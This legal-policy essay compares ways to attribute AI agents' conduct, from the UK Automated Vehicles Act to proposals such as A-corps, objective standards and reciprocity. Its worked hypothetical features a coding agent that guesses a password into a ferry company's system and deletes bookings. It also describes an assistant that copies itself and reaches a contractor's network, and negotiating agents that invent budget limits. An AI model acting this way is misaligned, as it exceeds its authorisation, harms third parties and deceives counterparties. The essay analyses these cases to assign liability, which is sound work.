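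Suppose the minister had authorised the feature for that road and McGee had left the pedals alone. He would be immune from prosecution for the car running the stop sign, even though he was looking for his phone. The insurer would pay the victims without an argument about who was careless, and would then try to recover the money from Tesla. The regulator could fine Tesla or suspend the authorisation.

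If the authorisation covered only motorways, McGee would probably still be immune. He would lose his immunity only if the feature was on in the wrong place because someone had deliberately interfered with the car's equipment, and he had done this or knew about it. Just pressing the button is not interference. The company therefore has good reason to prevent the feature from starting on other roads, which is close to what the Florida plaintiffs argued Tesla should have done.

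McGee's foot on the accelerator is harder to deal with. By definition, a user-in-charge is not controlling the car's motion. Pressing the accelerator controls it, so McGee would lose his immunity. But the feature might still count as on, because the 2024 Act leaves that to the authorisation, which must specify how the feature switches off. If pressing the pedal did not switch it off, McGee could be guilty of dangerous driving while his insurer had to pay as if the car had been driving itself. The regulator would need to settle this before the car went on sale.

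### Still waiting for an authorised car

Most of this is not yet in force. The insurer's liability under the 2018 Act has applied since April 2021, but it covered only cars on an official list. Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) noted in June that the list was still empty.

Under the 2024 Act, the minister cannot authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament have approved the safety principles. Simon Lightwood, a transport minister, opened a consultation on ten draft principles in June, as he told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*. The consultation closed on 9 September. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, CMS says it expects the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

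The marketing offences are not yet in force either. The government consulted in June 2025 on which terms to reserve, according to Weightmans' *Automated Vehicles*. The power to choose those terms has been in force since January 2026, but the offence of marketing that confuses drivers had not taken effect by mid-June.

The Act's permit scheme for driverless taxi and bus services is further ahead, and the government has been able to grant permits since 15 May 2026. A taxi service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which is treated as having consented if it doesn't reply within six weeks. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses what London should consider before agreeing, including road danger, congestion and access for disabled passengers.

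London's first robotaxis did not use this route. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the cars run on software from the British company Wayve and take bookings through Uber, and that they must carry a human driver because they have ordinary private hire licences.

### Could the method work for AI agents?

Varnholt's refrigeration agent could go through a similar process. It does one job in a known kind of building, so a regulator could write a standard for it, such as keeping frozen food below −18 °C. The authorisation could state which warehouses the agent may run without supervision. If the agent needed help, it could alert the night manager and leave the compressors running until somebody came. Varnholt could advertise "set a target and go home" only after the agent passed the test, and Varnholt would then be responsible for the agent's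 cooling decisions.

A general-purpose agent is much harder to classify. Say an accountant uses one on Monday to draft an email, which she reads before sending. On Tuesday she leaves the same agent to pay invoices overnight, and it sends $80,000 to a fraudster. The agent was a supervised tool on Monday and an unsupervised system on Tuesday, so a single label chosen before its release would be wrong for one of those uses. Its developer may not have known about either.

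The British Act already allows some variation, because it authorises particular features of a car for particular circumstances. A regulator could likewise authorise an agent to pay invoices of up to $500 to suppliers the customer has used before. But driving has one purpose, a detailed code of traffic offences and a familiar benchmark in the careful and competent driver. An agent that pays invoices, writes software and answers patients' questions would need a separate standard for each task, and there would be too many for a regulator to write.

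Supervision is also harder to define for an AI agent than for a car. Under the Act, a car is supervised if somebody is monitoring it and ready to intervene immediately. An AI agent may ask for approval every few minutes, and its user may click "yes" without reading. It may also run dozens of tasks at once, faster than anyone could follow. The accountant would be supervising in name only, and if the law counted that as supervision, the developer could make her responsible just by adding an approval button. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control.

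Cars have a version of this problem too. Drivers are tempted to stop watching the road when a Level 2 system almost never makes mistakes, yet the British Act leaves them fully responsible in criminal law. A carmaker could keep selling better driver assistance without ever applying for authorisation. The marketing offence discourages it from boasting about how rarely drivers have to intervene, but they would find that out for themselves.

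A handover requires a safe way to stop. A car can usually pull over, but an AI agent that has moved half a company's files or sent only the first of two linked payments may do more damage by stopping than by finishing. A developer could require the agent to ask for approval before it starts anything it can't reverse, but this works only if the agent can recognise those steps beforehand.

Some parts of the scheme would be useful even without a full system of authorisation. When a car has several authorised features, the Act requires that it be possible to tell which one was on at any moment. AI agents could keep a similar record of what the user approved, what the user saw before approving it, and what the agent did unattended. For the $80,000 payment, that record would show whether the accountant had approved the supplier or the agent had paid it while the accountant was asleep.

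The marketing offence would be harder to apply to AI agents. A regulator can test whether a car can drive itself on a given road, but whether an agent can safely work alone depends on the job. The regulator could require developers to name the jobs they claim an agent can do unsupervised. Developers could then advertise an agent that pays invoices unsupervised, but not one that "runs your business while you sleep".

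The hardest part of the British Act to copy for AI agents would be its default ban on unsupervised use. Under the Act, it will be a crime to run a car on a public road with nobody ready to take control unless the car has an authorised feature and a licensed operator. Without a similar rule for AI agents, developers could avoid the whole scheme by not seeking authorisation, leaving users responsible. But such a rule would also mean that every business that left an unapproved agent running overnight was breaking the law, which the police would find much harder to detect than an empty driving seat.

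## Proposals for a single rule of attribution

A regulator can test whether a car drives itself, but nobody could write such a test for every job an AI agent does. Legal scholars have instead proposed general rules that would attribute an AI system's acts the same way whatever its maker called it. Nearly all of these proposals deal with harm, and few also cover who owns what an AI system makes, so under most of them a company could still call its system autonomous to claim a right.

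Suppose Varnholt launches a coding agent that runs on Varnholt's servers and costs $500 a month. One Friday a parcel company, Pellworth, asks the agent for a program that plans delivery routes to save fuel, and everyone goes home. By Monday the agent has written a program worth $400,000. To test it on live timetables, the agent has also guessed the password to a ferry company's booking system and deleted a week of bookings. It wrote in its log that the bookings "may be real". The ferry company has to spend $150,000 to put things right. It had never dealt with Varnholt or Pellworth, and nobody at either company had told the agent to access the ferry company's system.

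Varnholt's contract with Pellworth calls the agent "a tool" and makes Pellworth responsible for what it does, but does not cover ownership of the code. If Varnholt wanted the code, it would do better to argue that the agent was autonomous and that Pellworth had only described a problem. In the United States, that argument could leave the code without copyright, like Thaler's picture, though Pellworth could still use the program and keep the source code secret.

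### A rule that already works for contracts

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, dealt with a version of this problem in American contract law. It covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that make deals without a person reviewing each one. Every state except New York has adopted it, and New York has its own statute. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) quotes Connecticut's version, under which two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" what they did.

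A company that lets software make deals can therefore be bound by deals it never saw. *From Slaves to Synths* (Chesterman 2026) compares the software to a pen, since a slip of the pen binds the writer. Gervais and Nay find the necessary intention in the company's decision to deploy the software for that purpose. Both explanations fit contract law, which has long judged people by what they appear to mean. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a Virginia case from 1954, a man who had signed a paper selling his farm insisted that it was a joke. The court made him sell anyway because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously.

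The model law defines an electronic agent as a program that acts "independently", while its official comments call the same program a person's "tool". The company is bound under either description, so it gains nothing by switching between them.

The rule does not settle whose electronic agent a program is. If Perplexity's assistant bought 400 kettles by mistake, the shop would still have to show that the assistant was acting for the customer, not Perplexity. The rule also covers only people who have agreed to do business electronically. The ferry company had made no such agreement, so it needs a rule that protects third parties.

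### Judging companies by an objective standard

Many legal rules depend on intent. Ayres and Balkin worry that companies could escape these rules by giving work to software, which in their view has no intentions. They argue that using an AI agent in place of a human should not lower anyone's duty of care.

One proposal would adapt two methods that courts already use. A court could presume that an AI system intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, much as the law treats someone who fires into a crowd as meaning to hit somebody. Or it could ignore intentions and ask whether the people who designed, trained and used the system behaved reasonably. If the law expects more than reasonable care from a person doing a job, such as managing clients' money, it would expect the same from a company that uses AI to do it.

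The law sometimes does require proof of a person's actual state of mind. An American politician who sues a newspaper for defamation must show that it knew the story was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, because journalists might otherwise be afraid to publish. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason does not apply to a chatbot, which has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. If a chatbot accuses someone of invented crimes, they would treat it as a badly designed product and ask whether its designers had tested it, filtered its output and warned its users.

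But a company that faced a negligence claim for every false sentence its chatbot wrote about a politician might block questions about politicians altogether, and its users would lose the true answers along with the false ones. Ayres and Balkin reply that a speaker who defames somebody is still liable even if listeners wanted to hear the speech. That is right, but the special protection for criticism of public figures exists partly for the sake of readers, and that reason still applies when a machine writes the words.

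The ferry company would do fairly well under this rule. A court would ask whether a reasonable developer would have let an agent use the internet all weekend without blocking it from strangers' accounts, and whether a reasonable customer would have left it unsupervised. Neither answer depends on what Varnholt calls the agent. The rule is harder to apply to crimes, because the federal hacking law requires intent and a court could not substitute a test of reasonableness.

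### Treating an AI system's conduct as intentional

Gervais and Nay think the law can go further and treat some of what AI systems do as intentional, as long as it keeps three questions apart. One is status, or whether an AI system has rights and duties of its own, and they would leave the answer at no. Another is attribution. The last is governance, which covers matters such as insurance, regulation and compensation funds. They offer five factors for deciding when to treat a system's conduct as intentional:

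- **Autonomy:** the system starts actions and chooses its methods without a person directing each step.
- **Persistence:** it keeps pursuing its goal when something gets in the way.
- **Reliance:** its designers built it to win people's trust.
- **Opacity:** nobody can reconstruct why it did what it did.
- **Setting:** it works where the risks are high, for example in health care or with children.

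Gervais and Nay tested some of this on AI agents. In fifty trials where one step after another failed, the agents looked for new methods and never drifted from their goal. In a hundred negotiations between two agents, both sides made up budget limits and costs, though nobody had told them to bluff. Gervais and Nay accept that the experiments took place in controlled settings and prove nothing about consciousness. But the results make it harder for a company to claim that it was surprised when its negotiating agent bluffed.

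Gervais and Nay argue that a court could find that an AI system acted intentionally without coming close to making it a legal person. They say that, unlike legal personality, the finding would apply to only one kind of claim and give the system no rights. Responsibility would also stay with a human or a company, as it does when an employer is liable for an employee's mistake.

That answers the worry about personhood, but the list of factors has another weakness. Autonomy and persistence are evidence that conduct had a purpose, while opacity and a risky setting are reasons to help the victim. Being hard to understand or being used in a hospital does not make software act more purposefully. A judge who weighed all five factors would partly be deciding who should pay and calling that decision a finding of intent. Gervais and Nay would probably accept this description, since they argue that legal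 intent has always been a device for allocating responsibility. Companies would still have to guess whether a system meets the test, especially since the same system could meet it in a negligence case and fail it in a criminal one.

The coding agent scores highly on autonomy and persistence because it broke into the booking system when it had no other way to get timetables. A court could attribute the break-in to the companies behind the agent. Gervais and Nay would divide responsibility between these companies according to what each controlled, but they give no formula for the shares.

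### Using the system's behaviour as evidence of human fault

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, treat a system's design and behaviour as evidence about the people who made and used it, and would not attribute intentions to the software itself. The goals it was built to pursue are evidence of what those people intended, and what it could predict is evidence of what they could have foreseen. Its safeguards show how careful they were. For a harm that involves many people and programs, they would map who influenced what in an Operational Agency Graph.

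Their approach could help the ferry company a great deal. Its lawyer would obtain the agent's log, find the note that the bookings "may be real", and argue that Varnholt should have foreseen the loss because its own product had flagged the risk. Mukherjee and Chang compare this to a drug company that calls a side effect unforeseeable when its own trials had predicted it. A user could also be at fault. If Pellworth had tricked the agent into ignoring a well-built safeguard, most of the blame would move to Pellworth, but it would move back to Varnholt if the safeguard was known to fail on ordinary requests.

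A developer would be liable only for harm that reasonable inquiry or the system's own predictions had revealed, or that weak safeguards had let happen, so this is not strict liability. Following recognised safety standards would count strongly in the developer's favour. Mukherjee and Chang call this a safe harbour, but it may protect developers less than it appears to, because they would also count what a model learned in training as evidence of what its developer should have known. A model trained on much of the internet has taken in accounts of nearly every kind of accident, so a court that applied this literally would find almost nothing unforeseeable. Mukherjee and Chang accept that courts would have to work out the limits.

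The comparison with the drug company is also imperfect. Its scientists had the trial results before they sold the drug, whereas the agent may have written its note a second before it deleted the bookings, when nobody at Varnholt was reading. The log proves that the risk was visible, but it isn't enough to establish whether reasonable care required Varnholt to have a monitor that would have caught the warning in time.

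### When nobody can separate the person from the machine

Mukherjee and Chang's work on what they call fluid agency builds a broader proposal on their point that nobody can reliably separate a user's contribution from an AI agent's. An early version, *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2025), suggested that the law "may need" to treat the two contributions as equivalent. By January 2026 they had concluded that it must do so wherever their origins cannot be traced. They mean that courts should stop trying to separate the contributions and should allocate rights and duties in some other way, not that people and machines are morally equal.

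Copyright law would presume that the person or business that organised the work was its author. They would have to keep records of prompts and edits and certify that a human had reviewed and approved the result. An opponent could rebut the presumption with clear evidence that the machine had worked alone. A similar British rule, adopted in 1988, treats whoever made the arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author. In patent law, the inventor would be the person who directed the search, checked the result and made it work, even if the crucial idea came from the AI.

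Mukherjee and Chang suggest making developers in dangerous fields strictly liable for harm and widening the liability of businesses that deploy AI. Companies could reduce what they owe by showing that they had tested and monitored the system properly. For common, smaller harms, they suggest funds that pay victims without proof of fault, like the US fund for vaccine injuries. They are particularly worried about an "enterprise responsibility gap", in which a business profits from an AI system but escapes liability because nobody can show where the problem began.

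Some critics fear that treating machine output as human work would devalue human creativity, and others point out that machines need no reward for creating. Mukherjee and Chang answer that their rule would reward only people, and that courts need a rule they can apply. A more serious difficulty is that AI agents often leave detailed records. The coding agent's log may record exactly what Pellworth typed and when the agent entered the booking system, though perhaps not why it did so. The ferry company can prove who broke its database without separating Pellworth's ideas from the agent's.

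The proposal also uses different tests for ownership and liability. Pellworth would probably own the code because it organised the work, although a rival who copied the code would point out that Pellworth only typed one request. Varnholt might have to pay the ferry company because it was better placed to prevent the break-in. Both results are sensible, but under these tests one company could still take the benefit while another bears the loss.

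### Giving the software its own legal identity

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, in the long run, giving the most sophisticated robots a special legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. The Commission never adopted the idea. According to Mukherjee and Chang, a European advisory committee called it inappropriate in 2017 and warned that it would encourage carelessness, and in 2019 a group of experts advised leaving liability with existing people and companies.

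Chesterman objects to electronic personhood because the manufacturer of a self-driving car could tell an injured pedestrian to collect damages from the car, which owns nothing. Personhood would protect developers who "program autonomy into systems and then disclaim control", much as limited liability protects shareholders. It is the only proposal in this section under which calling a system autonomous could help a company avoid paying damages, since the most autonomous systems would be the ones that qualified.

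Supporters can answer that the law could require each electronic person to carry insurance. The ferry company would then get its money, but it would get the same amount if the law required Varnholt or Pellworth to buy the insurance, and the law would not need to create a new kind of person.

Courts are unlikely to create a single rule of attribution on their own. American judges have given varying reasons for treating companies and other organisations as legal persons, such as their ability to own property, make contracts and sue. Mukherjee and Chang cite reviews of the law that conclude current AI systems don't qualify as legal persons. Chesterman thinks most countries could make AI systems legal persons but that none should do so now. He would rather make code traceable, impose strict duties of oversight and require companies to set money aside for possible harm.

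#### A registered company run by AI

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) make a more carefully developed proposal in *How to Count AIs*. They imagine a household AI assistant asked to speed up the internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' models. Months later, the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. By then some of the programs no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one accessed the network or on whose behalf.

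One proposal is the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", a company that AI systems run and people own. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court. Its owners' names would be on record, and it would act through a digital key. The AI system in charge could give other programs limited keys, such as one that allows purchases of up to $100. If a program misused its key, the A-corp could not argue that the program had exceeded its authority, because the law would recognise only the A-corp.

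Arbel and colleagues expect the risk of losing an A-corp's assets in a lawsuit to influence AI systems as well as their owners. An AI system needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so this risk would give it a reason to obey the law and to be careful about which programs it trusted. They stress that the system wouldn't need to feel fear or desire. Their argument assumes that it would plan around the loss of assets, and no A-corp exists on which to test that assumption.

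Suppose Pellworth's founder owns an A-corp that has $20,000 and runs the coding agent. The A-corp would own the new program and owe the debt, so the ferry company could collect its $150,000 from the sale of the program, which is worth $400,000. If the founder moved the program to Pellworth for nothing, the ferry company could normally collect only the $20,000, because the A-corp's owner would have limited liability. To collect more, it would have to rely on veil-piercing or on the rules against giving away assets that creditors need.

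Arbel and colleagues defend limited liability as a way to persuade people to register, and argue that making owners pay for harm they could not have prevented deters nothing. They would keep owners and developers liable for their own carelessness, and would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was necessary. Their point about deterrence is reasonable, but liability also serves to compensate for losses like the ferry company's.

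The digital key suits contracts, where the other side can check it before agreeing to anything, but an agent that guesses a password has no reason to show a key. Under the proposal, an A-corp has legally done nothing unless somebody used its key, although the records might still reveal which A-corp paid for the computers involved. Arbel and colleagues recognise that strangers can't choose whom they deal with and that some AI systems will lie about their identity, so the proposal would eventually make registration compulsory and punish businesses that deal with unregistered agents. This would make unregistered agents harder to operate, but it would not identify the one that deleted the bookings.

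### Making the developer or the beneficiary pay

Congress could choose who pays. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The ferry company is such a third party, so Varnholt, as the model's developer, would owe it money. The wording of Varnholt's contract with Pellworth would matter only when the two companies later divided the cost between themselves.

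The final text would need to specify whose intention counts in deciding what is "unintended." If Pellworth had secretly wanted the ferry company's data, Varnholt would argue that the rule should not apply because somebody did intend the break-in. If the rule did apply, Varnholt would have to pay for a customer's deliberate crime. A rule that always makes the developer pay first also gives customers less reason to be careful, unless the developer can recover part of the money from a customer who was at fault.

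A reciprocity rule would put the loss on whoever claims the benefit. Varnholt would be liable for the deleted bookings if it claimed the route-planning program because its agent wrote it, as would Pellworth if it claimed the program instead. This is the most direct response to a company that claims an AI system's earnings but denies liability for the losses it causes. English property law has a comparable principle. In *Halsall v Brizell* (1957), a court held that people who used an estate's private roads and drains could not refuse to help pay for their upkeep. The House of Lords later limited the principle to burdens connected with the benefit. The ferry company's loss would probably meet that condition, because the agent caused it while testing the program.

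The rule's weakness is that developers rarely want the output. Varnholt could give all code to its customers in the small print and transfer the liability with it, which is close to what xAI would like for Grok's images. Counting Varnholt's fee as a benefit would not help much. If the companies split the $150,000 loss in proportion to their gains, $500 for Varnholt and $400,000 for Pellworth, Varnholt would pay $187, even if its design was entirely to blame. The rule also cannot assign liability when an agent produces only harm, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and gained nothing useful.

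Reciprocity would work better as a limit on what a company may argue. A company that claimed an agent's work could not then deny that the agent was acting for it when the agent caused harm in doing that work. Other companies would remain liable for their own carelessness, whether or not they had claimed anything. Varnholt could not escape liability by giving the code away, and Pellworth could not keep the program while denying responsibility for the break-in. Unlike judicial estoppel, this limit would not depend on an earlier lawsuit, and someone uninvolved in the company's earlier claim could invoke it.

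### The code and the damage under each proposal

| | Who owns the code? | Who pays the ferry company? | Does Varnholt's label matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Electronic contracting rule** | The rule does not cover this | The rule does not cover strangers | No, where the rule applies |
| **Ayres and Balkin: objective standards** | Left to existing law | Whichever company was unreasonable | No |
| **Gervais and Nay: five factors** | Left to existing law | The companies behind the agent, according to their roles | Very little, because the factors concern what the system does |
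| **Mukherjee and Chang: behaviour as evidence** | Left to existing law | Whoever the design and logs show to be at fault, or nobody | No |
| **Mukherjee and Chang: equivalent contributions** | Pellworth, unless the agent clearly worked alone | Probably Varnholt or Pellworth, or a compensation fund | It could help a rival attack Pellworth's copyright |
| **Electronic persons** | Unclear | The agent, so perhaps nobody | Yes, because greater autonomy could qualify the agent |
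| **A-corp** | The A-corp | The A-corp, then any person or company at fault | No, because registration decides |
| **SAFE AI Act draft** | Left to existing law | Varnholt | Probably not |
| **Reciprocity as a limit** | Left to existing law | Whoever claims the code, and anyone careless | No, but claiming the code does |

Under the proposals that leave ownership to existing law, Varnholt could still call the agent autonomous when it wants the code. That may not matter very often, because a clear contract can settle who owns the output before work starts. The ferry company had no chance to make such a contract, which is a good reason for the proposals to concentrate on harm.

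### Deterring too much or too little

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence against proposals for stricter liability, partly because developers don't receive all the benefits of what they release. Suppose the coding agent is worth $10 million a year to its users and the public, of which Varnholt collects $2 million. It also causes $3 million of harm a year that no reasonable precaution would prevent. If Varnholt had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $1 million a year and withdraw a product that left society $7 million better off. Under negligence, it would keep selling the agent, but strangers would bear the $3 million.

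Varnholt might avoid the first outcome by raising its prices, since its customers would still be getting a bargain. Raising prices works less well when the benefits spread to people who pay nothing, such as other programmers who learn from the code. Strict liability therefore makes most sense where customers receive most of the benefit and can pay for the risk. A compensation fund could also help by paying the ferry company without letting a single accident put a developer out of business.

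Small developers are a problem for almost every proposal. A two-person company might not survive a $150,000 judgment, and the tests and records that earn protection under Mukherjee and Chang's approach cost proportionally more for a small business than for OpenAI. But exempting small companies would leave the ferry company uncompensated just because a small company injured it. A small company can also cause more harm than it can pay for, so the threat of a lawsuit may not make it careful enough. Compulsory insurance would address both concerns if insurers could price it. Mukherjee and Chang think insurers could do this more easily if they could inspect a system's goals, predictions and safeguards. Insurers might then refuse to cover badly designed agents, which would keep some of them off the market without a regulator.

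#### Models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models publish the files that make a model work, so anyone can run a copy or change it. The developers may never know who uses a copy, and they can't monitor it or switch it off. Arbel and colleagues point to a version of an OpenAI model from which members of the public had removed most of the safeguards. Making the original developer pay for everything such copies do would discourage publication, but if only the user had to pay, victims would often be unable to identify whom to sue.

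Ayres and Balkin handle this fairly well because they would judge each company by its part in the chain. If one company trained a model, another adapted it, and a third offered it to the public, each would owe the care reasonable for its role. The original developer could still be liable for publishing a model it knew was good at breaking into computers, but it would not automatically be liable for what others did after modifying it. If Varnholt had built its coding agent on a downloaded model and removed the rule against using other people's passwords, Varnholt would be the obvious company to sue.

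The reciprocity rule would also spare a developer that gave its model away and claimed nothing. That seems fair when the developer is a university, but less fair when it is a large company that publishes a free model to attract customers to its paid services.

### Who has to prove what happened

Even under a rule that does not depend on labels, the ferry company loses if it cannot prove its case. The company knows that somebody deleted its bookings, but Varnholt has the logs, the test results and the engineers. Proving that Varnholt's design was unreasonable could cost more than the $150,000 at stake.

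Ramakrishnan proposes two helpful changes to negligence law. The first would let a victim take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or plainly failed to perform as safely as people were entitled to expect. Product liability already has a similar malfunction rule. Under the second, developers would owe a duty of care for economic or emotional harm when a model's behaviour closely resembled serious human wrongdoing. This would address some courts' reluctance to award damages for purely financial losses. Guessing a password and deleting records is close enough to human hacking that the ferry company could probably use both changes, though Varnholt could still convince the jury that it had been careful.

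Gervais and Nay would let courts draw conclusions against a company that controls an AI system but cannot explain what the system did. Mukherjee and Chang's approach alone would give Varnholt a reason to build an agent that logs fewer warnings, because a logged warning could prove that Varnholt should have foreseen the harm. Adding Gervais and Nay's rule would remove much of that incentive, because courts would also hold missing records against the company.

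Ramakrishnan warns that liability discourages developers from looking for new dangers and telling anyone what they find, because research that reveals a risk can become evidence in the next lawsuit. A court can penalise Varnholt for failing to keep a log, but it can't easily penalise it for failing to run an experiment that nobody thought of. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or independent experts to have the power to check that developers are investigating risks properly before any harm occurs.
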